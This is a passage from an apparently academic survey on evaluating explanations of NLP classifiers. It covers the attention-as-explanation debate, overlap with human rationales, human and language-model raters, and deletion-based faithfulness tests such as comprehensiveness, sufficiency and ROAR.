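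How well an explanation fits a classifier depends on which queries are used to test it. Suppose the classifier gives "not bad" a probability of 0.8, "not" alone 0.3, "bad" alone 0.1, and an empty text 0.5. An explanation that adds a score for each word present to a constant can reproduce the first three answers exactly, with a constant of −0.4 and scores of 0.7 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad". But it predicts a probability of −0.4 for the empty text, where the classifier gives 0.5. If the empty text is added to the queries and all four have equal weight, the best-fitting constant and scores miss each answer by 0.225. Méloux and colleagues call the error that remains for the best admissible explanation the residual risk. A high value means that the chosen form of explanation is inadequate, in this case because "not" changes what "bad" contributes and separate scores cannot express that.

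An author could pick the three parts so that a favourite explanation comes out best. Méloux and colleagues accept this, and ask only that authors report the choice so that readers can see it. They don't expect every paper to use the notation, but authors should be able to name the three parts if asked. If several explanations are equally good, the authors should report all of them.

The scheme is not meant for exploratory work, or for studies of what people understand from an explanation.

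### Three levels of evaluation

For claims that involve people, an author also has to decide how closely the test should resemble real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system's explanations, or students use a homework-hint system and then take a test. If the full task takes too long, domain experts may do a simpler or partial version. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones people have written to help others do the same task. This level gives the strongest evidence of usefulness because it directly measures whether the system serves its purpose, but it is expensive and experts have little time.

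Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change in the input to get a different output. The researcher can recruit more people for less money and isolate one factor, such as which explanations people grasp under time pressure. However, the result is less certain to hold for the doctors.

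Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy, such as a model's sparsity, instead of experiments with people. It suits methods that are not yet mature and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy.

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms, so for them a test without people is a substitute for a test with people. This doesn't hold for faithfulness, because a user study would be no better than a deletion test as evidence of which words the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that produces random highlights, and its users do better at their task although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. An author who claims faithfulness has to run a test without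 human judgement and justify it as a measure of faithfulness. The best-known dispute in the field shows how much the conclusion can then depend on the choice of test.

### The attention dispute

In 2019, many text classifiers combined a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, with an attention layer. The network produced a hidden state $h_t$ for each word, and the attention layer gave each state a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1. The classifier made its prediction from the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap of the words, and readers took the words with the highest weights to be the reason for the prediction.

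In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two properties they thought faithful attention heat-maps should have. The attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. The tests used datasets for text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

For the agreement test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left each word out, then compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones). On IMDb film reviews, attention had a $\tau$ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leaving words out. Both figures were below 0.15 when the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts. Gradients and leaving words out generally agreed better with each other than either did with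 attention. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processed each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent hidden states caused the low agreement, because each state can carry information from the whole text, so a high weight on the state for "waste" need not mean that the word itself mattered.

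Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but, in the classification tasks, changed the output by no more than 0.01. They frequently found such weights. In one negative review, the original heat-map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction was 0.01 with both. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction. Detecting diabetes in hospital notes was an exception, since changing the weights for positive cases did change the output, probably because a few words are enough to determine the answer.

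Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the agreement test convincing but not the alternative weights. The attention layer learned its weights together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace substituted weights that no trained model had produced. Jain and Wallace also ran a separate search for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output, and its success is unsurprising. A prediction can also have more than one good explanation, so finding alternative weights does not rule out the original ones.

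They proposed four tests of their own, on the binary classification tasks:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets the classifier did almost as well as before (an F1 score of 0.960 instead of 0.964 on one of them), so those datasets could show nothing about attention either way.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For negative diabetes cases it varied a lot, which made Jain and Wallace's alternatives there less impressive.
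- They trained a whole new model to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. This worked, though the attention moved less than in the searches on single texts.
- They gave the weights to a simpler classifier that saw each word in isolation. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.700 with those of the imitating model.

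Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something real about which words matter. They also confirmed that alternative attention weights exist, and cautioned anyone who wants the one true, faithful explanation of a prediction. They wrote that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one is looking for plausible explanations or faithful ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg located the disagreement in the assumptions behind the tests. They found three in the literature, and did not endorse any of them:

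- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
- **The prediction assumption.** On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs.
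- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Heat-maps can then be faithful, and one can test them by erasing words.

Jain and Wallace's alternative heat-maps count against attention under the prediction assumption, because the explanation differs although the text and the output are the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, so they insisted on training a complete second model. Lyu and colleagues' two cats are a counterexample to the prediction assumption, and their sorting algorithms are a counterexample to the model assumption. The imitating model may therefore have reasoned differently from the original, in which case its different attention was not a fault. Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with the effect of leaving words out seems to need the linearity assumption, which fails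 for phrases like "not bad".

The test with the simpler classifier has a different weakness. It scores predictions against the gold labels, so it shows that attention picks out words useful for the task, but a model might have relied on other words to make its predictions. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using gold labels in tests of faithfulness, this test would be weak evidence.

None of the 2019 experiments was badly done, but each team tested a different version of the claim that attention is explanation. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested another version, whether attention helps people understand a model, and found that it did not. That result is about usefulness rather than faithfulness. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites an objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why attention needed to be faithful when other measures of word importance already existed.

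The general question is still open. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the matter contested. But researchers have become more careful in practice. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models say words they were told to avoid, treats attention as showing where information is routed, not whether the model uses it. *Attention Degradation* goes further by shifting 16–24% of the attention in generative language models and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted.

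*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the most useful answer so far. It first defines a piece of text as influencing an output if removing it would substantially affect that output. Averaging the weights of a transformer's many attention heads predicts such effects unreliably, so the paper's method learns how much weight to give each head from the measured effects of removing random parts of the text. The resulting scores were about as accurate as those from methods that repeat many removals for every new text, and they took far less computation. Attention can therefore be good evidence of influence in this sense, once it is calibrated against interventions. The result doesn't show that raw heat-maps are reliable, and any problem with defining influence by removal also applies to it.

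### Which tests could refute which claims

The table below pairs common claims with tests they could fail. A failure is evidence against a claim only to the extent that the test's assumptions hold. For example, if ablating a component changes nothing, another component may have taken over its function. The row on honesty adapts a case from Joshi and colleagues in which honest texts also happen to be formal.

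| Claim | Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Readers find the explanation reasonable | Readers compare it with alternatives, without knowing which is which | They like the alternatives just as much |
| These words mattered to this output | Delete or replace them, then do the same with random words | The output changes no more than it does for random words |
| The model relies on these words in general | Repeat the deletion over a stated range of inputs | The average effect is no larger than for random words |
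| The method finds the real cause of a prediction | Plant a known cause in the data or the model | The method ranks other inputs above it |
| The activations hold information that the model learned | Train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights | The probe does equally well on both |
| The model uses that information | Change it inside the activations | The output stays the same |
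| A feature stands for honesty | Vary honesty and formality separately | The feature follows formality |
| A circuit is enough to produce a behaviour | Ablate everything outside it | The behaviour disappears |
| It is the only such circuit | Search for others | A different circuit does as well |
| A different activation would have made the model refuse this prompt | Rerun the prompt with that activation and a stated set of variables held fixed | The model still complies |
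| The reasons a model writes down produced its answer | Alter the input so that a stated reason no longer applies | The answer stays the same |
| The explanation helps people with a task | Users do the task with and without it | They do no better with it |

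## Comparing explanations with human judgements

A researcher can test whether people find an explanation reasonable by asking them to rate it, or by asking them to explain the answer themselves and measuring how well the two explanations match. Both tests are fairly easy to run, but it is harder to say what a good score is evidence for.

### Scoring the overlap with human rationales

Annotators read each text and mark the words that support its label, and these words are the human rationale. The researcher runs the interpretability method on the same texts and compares $M$, the set of words the method marks, with $H$, the set that people marked:

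$$P=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|},\qquad R=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the method's marked words that people also marked, recall $R$ is the share of people's marked words that the method also marked, and $F_1$ is their harmonic mean. In the film review, suppose people mark "the acting is superb" and the method marks "but", "acting" and "superb". Two of the method's three words match, so precision is 0.67. Those two are half of the four words people marked, so recall is 0.50 and $F_1$ is 0.57.

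That score is less impressive than it looks, because a method that marked all nine words would get 0.62, with a precision of 4/9 and perfect recall. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The method and the people agree on six of the nine words (67%), and random markings with the same numbers of words would agree on 52% on average. Kappa is therefore $(0.67-0.52)/(1-0.52)=0.31$, compared with 0 for a method that marks every word.

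*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that puts seven existing datasets into one format, is the standard collection of human rationales. It scores overlap in three ways, one of which is the token-level F1 above, where a token is a word or part of a word.

Another measure compares spans, which are unbroken stretches of text. The overlap of two spans is the number of tokens they share divided by the total number of distinct tokens they cover. A method's span counts as a match if its overlap with a human span exceeds 0.5. In the film review, the method's three words are three separate spans, and none has an overlap above 0.25 with the human span, so the span F1 is 0. If the method also marked the "is" between "acting" and "superb", those three words would form one matching span and the F1 would be 0.67.

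Methods that score every word need a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off. The researcher selects the top-scoring word, then the top two, and so on, and plots precision against recall at each step. The area under this curve (AUPRC) is 1 if every word that people marked outranks every word they didn't. For a random ranking, it is roughly the share of words that people marked, so the same value can be good on one dataset and poor on another. Random scores gave an AUPRC of 0.26 on ERASER's film reviews but 0.59 on its commonsense questions, where LIME scored only 0.54.

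The measures can also rank methods differently. DeYoung and colleagues trained a model that selects words from a film review and classifies the review from those words alone, once with human rationales as training data and once without. The version trained on rationales had a higher span F1 (0.12 against 0.01) but a lower token F1 (0.29 against 0.32).

### How far annotators agree

| ERASER dataset | What annotators justified | Average length in tokens | Agreement (kappa) |
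|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical trial found an effect | 4,761 | not measured |
| BoolQ | A yes/no answer from a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative sentiment | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Whether sources support or refute a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | An answer that draws on several sentences | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | An answer to a commonsense question | 28 | 0.62 |
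| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 0.74 |

These figures somewhat overstate agreement between annotators, because for BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote.

The instructions also determine what counts as a rationale. Annotators of the original film reviews marked enough to justify the label but not necessarily all the evidence, so a method could lose precision by marking a good phrase they had skipped. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive rationales for part of the dataset. *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) provides English and Chinese texts annotated with rationales meant to be sufficient, compact and comprehensive. In e-SNLI, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence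 when the two sentences were neutral towards each other, so a method that marked the first sentence would lose points because of the annotation rule.

Some disagreement between annotators is systematic. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) reports that annotators from different demographic groups gave different rationales, and that the 16 models tested agreed best with older and/or white annotators. A majority vote hides these differences, and a method's score can depend on which annotators were in the majority.

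### Language models against human rationales

Brandl and Eberle asked four open-weight language models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, to classify texts and then mark the words that supported their answers. Agreement with people was mostly moderate on English film reviews, with kappas of 0.4 to 0.6. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 on news articles about forced labour, depending on which sign of forced labour the model had to find, and from 0.12 to 0.24 on claims about climate change. The three annotators of the climate claims reached an average kappa of only 0.36 with each other, so a model could hardly have scored much higher. The study covers only texts that the model classified correctly, so it doesn't show how models explain their mistakes.

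Other researchers report better agreement. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025), some models' F1 against human annotations was higher than the F1 between two humans. That comparison excludes texts for which a model's output was invalid. To measure alignment with individual annotators, the paper compares each model with two people and keeps the better score. This favours the models, because each human annotator is compared with only one colleague.

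Language models now also generate some of the rationales that other methods are scored against. *LIME-LLM* (2026) used a language model to annotate thousands of texts, with a prompt chosen by comparing the model's rationales with 30 hand-marked examples per dataset. The F1 between the model's rationales and people's was 0.88 for sentences with grammatical errors but 0.66 for film reviews, where people had not marked about 40% of the words the model marked. High overlap with such a reference therefore shows agreement with a language model, and only indirectly with people.

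Measuring overlap with human explanations works much better for highlighted words than for written explanations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that written explanations have no ground truth. Two people can justify the same answer well in quite different sentences, so researchers usually have people rate written explanations instead.

### Asking people to rate explanations

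Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations*, advise researchers to decide first whom an explanation is for and what it should help them do, then choose raters, a task and criteria to suit. Crowdworkers may be suitable raters for a claim about lay readers. For each of 230 examples in *REV* (2022), crowdworkers read a question, an answer and an explanation, and judged whether the explanation justified the answer. Those who said yes then rated how much new information it supplied, from "none" to "enough". Three workers judged each explanation, and a majority vote decided whether it justified the answer. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) asked crowdworkers which of two models' explanations better supported the decision. Preferences are easier to give than scores, but the preferred explanation may still be poor.

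Testing a claim about how lawyers judge explanations requires lawyers. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages behind its predictions. Four legal experts wrote the rating guidelines and revised them over twelve pilot cases. One expert then marked rationales in ten further cases. Another, who saw nothing else of each case, judged whether the marked and extracted passages supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. ISR's passages met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven. Many of the extracted passages were sentence fragments or isolated dates.

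Raters have to see the model's answer to judge whether an explanation justifies it, but the explanation may change their view of the answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that rationales written by language models sway people's ratings of how plausible an answer is. Researchers can detect this effect by recording raters' own answers before showing them the explanation. If raters see only the explanation and have to guess the model's answer, the study tests prediction rather than plausibility.

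Authors should report how well raters agreed, whatever the question, because raters can disagree even on a narrow one. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators predicted grammatical features of languages from evidence in a prompt almost perfectly, with an average F1 of 0.96. They also judged whether a language model's rationale contradicted the same evidence. On average they found contradictions in 20.9% of rationales, but their agreement on which ones was only moderate (0.415 on Fleiss' kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two raters).

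### How readers misread highlighted words

The quality of a heat-map rating depends on how accurately the rater reads the heat-map. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read them. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from online reviews, with every word shaded in red according to its supposed importance to a sentiment model, although the importance scores were random. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then used a statistical model of the 7,500 ratings to separate the effect of the shading from the effects of other properties of the word and sentence.

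Shading had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly understood the display. But at the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and were lower in long sentences. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings, which suggests people partly reported what would have mattered to them. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3, doubting that punctuation could be important. In the film review, readers would probably overestimate "superb" relative to an equally shaded "but", which is shorter and less emotional.

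A German study with 25 people and a fact-checking task confirmed the effects of word and sentence length. Word length also had an effect when another 60 people rated English sentences shown with scores from integrated gradients, a real attribution method. Showing the scores as bar charts above the words removed this effect, because each word then had the same drawing area, but most of the other biases remained. Researchers who ask people to rate highlights are therefore testing the display along with the method, and should use the same display for every method they compare.

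### Language models as raters

Ratings from people are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers now have a language model rate explanations. They usually check the model by having people rate a sample and measuring how well its ratings agree with theirs. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of such models, shows that correlation isn't enough for this check, because a model that always scored one point too high would correlate perfectly with people but never agree with them. The paper therefore also calculates kappa between each model and the human raters, and compares it with the average kappa between the raters themselves, which was 0.80.

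Some models agree closely with human raters when judging explanations. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), three models judging explanations of forecasts agreed with the majority of human raters on 92–93% of 60 items, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.84. In the legal study, the best of three models reached a kappa of only 0.40 with the expert on whether passages were sufficient (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71, based on 30 sets of passages). *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that two models agreed closely about the trustworthiness of explanations, while a third model's ratings were unrelated to either's. No model's ratings correlated significantly with the results of a user study, but the highest correlation was 0.50, so the comparison was probably too small to distinguish a useless rater from a decent one.

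A model rater can be reliable on one question and not on another, so authors should validate it on each question separately. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) did this for explanations of circuits. Its model raters agreed with people at a kappa of only 0.48 on the soundness of an explanation's validation plan, and the paper dropped that question from its official metrics.

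Pooling the questions can hide such failures. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate eight qualities of explanations for predictions from tabular data, and compared its ratings of four explanations with those of 48 people. The overall rank correlation was 0.69, but this pooled all eight qualities, so it could arise largely because both people and the model rate clarity higher than, say, actionability. Within single qualities, the correlations ranged from −0.89 to 1.00, each based on only four explanations.

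One of the eight questions was how closely the explanation reflected the model's real reasoning. For SHAP and LIME, GPT-5.4's answers had almost no relation to how much the output changed when the inputs marked as important were removed (a rank correlation of −0.13), so asking a rater about faithfulness doesn't necessarily measure it.

Language models judge explanations better when the case contains the information needed to check them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three models whether a denied request would be allowed if exactly the facts named in an explanation were changed, and compared their ratings with the known answers. The AUROC, which is the chance that a rater scores a randomly chosen valid explanation above a randomly chosen invalid one, was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.67 for the weakest model. Luna's ratings of general "quality" had an AUROC of 0.94 when the quality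 question came just after this one and 0.89 when it was asked alone, so authors should report the wording and order of their questions.

### Can human judgement show that an explanation is faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that it cannot. Their argument about ratings and human rationales can be set out in four steps:

1. To judge faithfulness, people would have to know how the model reached its output.
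2. They don't know, and if they did, they wouldn't need the explanation.
3. They judge instead by what seems to them a good reason for the output.
4. Their judgement therefore measures plausibility.

They object to gold labels for a separate reason. Gold labels represent what the model should have done, so a test that uses them favours explanations of that behaviour, even when the model did something else.

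Step 2 is the most open to challenge, because someone who has intervened on a model or planted a rule in it knows part of how it works. In that case, though, the evidence comes from the intervention or the planted rule, and the person only reads the result. Annotators who see only a film review, and nothing of the classifier, have no such knowledge.

Authors can reply that they claim only plausibility. A fact-checker may want the sentences that refute a claim and not care whether the model used them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a plausible rationale earns a model credit for generating rationales, but not for explaining the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg would not object, since they ask only that authors say which property they are testing.

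Agreement with people can be weak evidence of faithfulness if the model is known to use the same cues as people. Suppose a classifier does so on 80% of reviews, so a faithful method agrees with people on 80%. If unfaithful methods mark words more or less at random and agree on 20%, agreement on one review multiplies the odds that the method is faithful by four. But a language model trained on many human explanations might agree on 95% of reviews regardless of which cues the classifier used. Compared with that alternative, agreement slightly lowers the odds. Agreement is therefore much better evidence for a gradient method, which isn't trained on human rationales, than for an explanation written by a language model.

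Comparing explanations with human judgements also requires evidence that the model uses the same cues as people, which can't be assumed. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that human rationales don't necessarily do well on automatic tests of how rationales affect a model's output. A researcher who has already used interventions to show which cues a model uses could generally test the explanations the same way.

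Now suppose the film-review classifier is right for a wrong reason: it gives 0.90 to any review containing "but", so it still gives that score to "The acting is superb but the plot is dull". A method that marks only "but" is perfectly faithful yet has an F1 of 0 against the human rationale, while one that marks "the acting is superb" has an F1 of 1 even though the classifier used none of those words. If the method in the running example, which marks "but", "acting" and "superb", left out "but", its F1 would rise from 0.57 to 0.67, although "but" is the only word that affected the classifier's score.

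The explanation is still plausible in this case, since "the acting is superb" is a good reason to call the review positive. But the stronger claim is false because the classifier and the annotators use different cues, and the overlap score would not show this difference.

ERASER's results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. DeYoung and colleagues scored attention, gradients and LIME on agreement with people and on comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's confidence drops when the top-scoring words are deleted. On film reviews, attention agreed best with people (an AUPRC of 0.42, against 0.39 for gradients and 0.28 for LIME) but had the smallest drop (0.13, against 0.14 for gradients and 0.19 for LIME). The two rankings were also exact opposites on MultiRC and CoS-E, though LIME came first on both measures on FEVER and e-SNLI. Deletion has its own problems, but agreement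 with people is clearly not a substitute for it.

Human judgement is more informative when other evidence already supports the explanation's faithfulness. Namazov and colleagues tested how MaRC's passages affected the classifier, and they did far better than random ones. If those tests are right, the lawyer's verdict mainly shows that the classifier predicts violations on grounds a lawyer wouldn't accept. Otherwise, MaRC may be at fault, and the lawyer's ratings aren't enough to tell whether the problem is MaRC or the classifier.

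## Deleting parts of the input to test an explanation

Researchers who doubt that people can judge faithfulness usually test it on the model itself. If the model relied on the words an explanation marks as important, removing them should change the output, and keeping only those words should roughly preserve it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into a pair of scores that is still in wide use. Let $r$ be the marked words, $x_{-r}$ the text without them, and $f$ the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text $x$. Then

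$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{-r}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r).$$

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low on sufficiency. Some later papers reverse the sign of one of these scores, so readers have to check whether higher or lower is better.

Deleting "but", "acting" and "superb" from the film review leaves "The plot is dull the is" and lowers the classifier's probability from 0.90 to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. Keeping only those three words gives a probability of 0.82, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. Deleting three random words lowers the probability by only 0.12 on average.

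The comparison with random words is good evidence that the output depended on the marked words as a group, but it is little evidence about each word individually. "Superb" might account for nearly all of the 0.55, in which case a method that marked "superb", "the" and "is" would score almost as well. To defend the doubtful word "but", a researcher would have to delete it separately. The average of 0.12 also doesn't show how much the results for random words varied. There are only 84 ways to choose three words out of nine, so the researcher could try them all and report how many cause a drop of more than 0.55.

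Sufficiency needs its own comparison, because 0.82 is unimpressive if the classifier gives 0.80 to an empty text. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) rescales the result so that an empty text scores 0 and the full text scores 1. If the classifier gave the empty text a probability of 0.50, the three words would retain $(0.82-0.50)/(0.90-0.50)$, or 80% of the signal. If it gave the empty text 0.80, they would retain only 20%.

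Many methods score every word and leave open how many to delete. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. If $K$ is the set of sizes and $r_k$ the top-scoring words at size $k$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\big[f(x)-f(x_{-r_k})\big],$$

and likewise for sufficiency. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It suits long documents better than the film review, where the three smallest sizes all come to less than one word.

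The table gives some of their averages, with comprehensiveness before sufficiency.

| Method | Film reviews | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.21 / 0.01 | 0.44 / 0.39 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 / 0.33 | 0.03 / 0.12 | 0.08 / 0.49 |

On FEVER, attention was hardly better than a random ranking. On e-SNLI, its top words preserved the prediction less well than random words did. Finding this required comparing attention's scores with those of a random baseline.

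### Choices that change the ranking

Each decision about how to compute a deletion score can change which method scores best. One is how many words an explanation may mark. A method that marked all nine words of the review would have a perfect sufficiency of 0, because keeping the marked words would leave the review intact. Sun therefore removes the same number of tokens for every type of explanation. Sun also counts changed labels instead of measuring changes in probability. The running example then passes both tests, since a probability of 0.35 makes the label negative and 0.82 leaves it positive. Labels are easier to understand than probabilities, but counting changed labels would miss a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.51.

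Even when the number of deleted words is fixed, the choice of number can change which method scores better. Suppose one method ranks "superb" first and filler words next, while another ranks "acting" first, "superb" second and "but" third. The first method probably scores better if the researcher deletes one word, and the second if the researcher deletes three.

Results also depend on whether words or whole sentences are deleted. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared how strongly the same deletions affected different language models. The median agreement between two models was 0.451 for whole sentences but only 0.168 for single words. The effects of single words may be mostly noise, or the models may differ in how they use them. Either way, a result from word deletions on one model is a poor guide to another.

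Researchers also have to decide what to replace the missing words with. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed the same random words from texts in five ways and measured how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa lost. Accuracy fell relatively little when they used a mask token, the placeholder on which these models train, or hid the words from the attention mechanism. Setting the words' embeddings (their numerical representations) to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using a mask token, and cutting the words out lowered it by up to 5 points more than hiding them. These findings don't fully apply to current generative models, because masking makes their output degenerate, according to Basu and Chakraborty.

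Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI with deletion, attention won 86.4% of these comparisons and the gradient method won 83.7%. With replacement, attention won only 42.6%, while the gradient method stayed at 83.4%. The choice between deletion and replacement would have determined here whether a researcher narrowly preferred attention or rejected it.

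This was the most extreme case. In 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching between deletion and replacement moved attention's score across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. The median gap on short texts was 1.7 points. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher score, probably because what remains after deleting four-fifths of a long review barely resembles a review. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any gap as uncertainty about the method, which seems sensible and takes little extra work. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a similar experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the replacement value.

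### The problem of unnatural texts

"The plot is dull the is" is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The fall to 0.35 may be due to the loss of "superb", or the classifier may behave erratically on broken text. Comparing with random deletions helps because they also break the text, but they may break it differently. Deleting "the" and "is" leaves something like a headline, whereas deleting "acting" and "superb" leaves a sentence without a subject or a verdict.

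The best-known evidence that such damage can be large comes from images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour. The accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the images still held plenty of usable information, and the first classifier failed largely because it had never seen such images. The effect on text may well be smaller, since neighbouring pixels repeat each other far more than neighbouring words do.

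Hase and colleagues think the usual objection is badly put. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the words is clearly what lowered its confidence. The problem is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on accidents such as the model's random initial weights.

Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in the model's sentiment training. Every importance score therefore compares the model's output for a word with an output that the training data did not determine. This objection is stronger than a general worry about odd-looking text, because it means the score doesn't measure whether the model relies on the word.

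### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the supposedly important inputs from both the training and test data, trains a new model, and measures how far accuracy falls. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the removed inputs were probably informative. Several popular methods for explaining image classifiers did no better than random under this test. The test took a lot of computation because it required training five models on each of 540 modified datasets.

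ROAR can score a faithful method poorly when the input contains redundant information. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model may rely only on "great". A faithful method marks "great" as important, but a model retrained without that word can use "liked" and lose no accuracy. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, fixed this by recomputing the importance scores after each round of masking and retraining, so that the next round masks "liked". On artificial data with four interchangeable informative features, this recursive version removed features in the correct order, unlike ordinary ROAR.

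Madsen and colleagues summarise the result as the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the method. They divide this by the area for a method whose first deletions destroy all the useful information. The maximum score is therefore 100%, and zero or less means the method is no better than random. Across eight datasets, none of the four methods they tested was consistently best. Integrated gradients scored 57% on SNLI with RoBERTa but −14% with a recurrent network. It also needed about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient. The variation between models and datasets supports Jacovi and Goldberg's preference for judging faithfulness separately for each model and task.

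A serious drawback of retraining is that the researcher ends up testing a different model. A good score shows that the marked words carry information about the label that this kind of model can learn, not that the original film-review classifier used them. Masking can also leak the label. If the method masks "bad" in negative reviews only, any review that still contains "bad" is probably positive, and the new model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can only make a method look worse than it is. They also say that retraining is hard to apply to large language models.

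*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) makes a newer and more damaging criticism. Song and colleagues blurred finished heat-maps of images without looking at the model or the image again. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet a standard blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be the shape of the removed regions. On one dataset, removing half of each image as scattered random pixels left an accuracy of 71%, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left 28%, although neither choice depends on what a model uses. Methods that mark whole phrases may have a similar advantage in text, but Song and colleagues tested only images.

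### Training the model on masked texts

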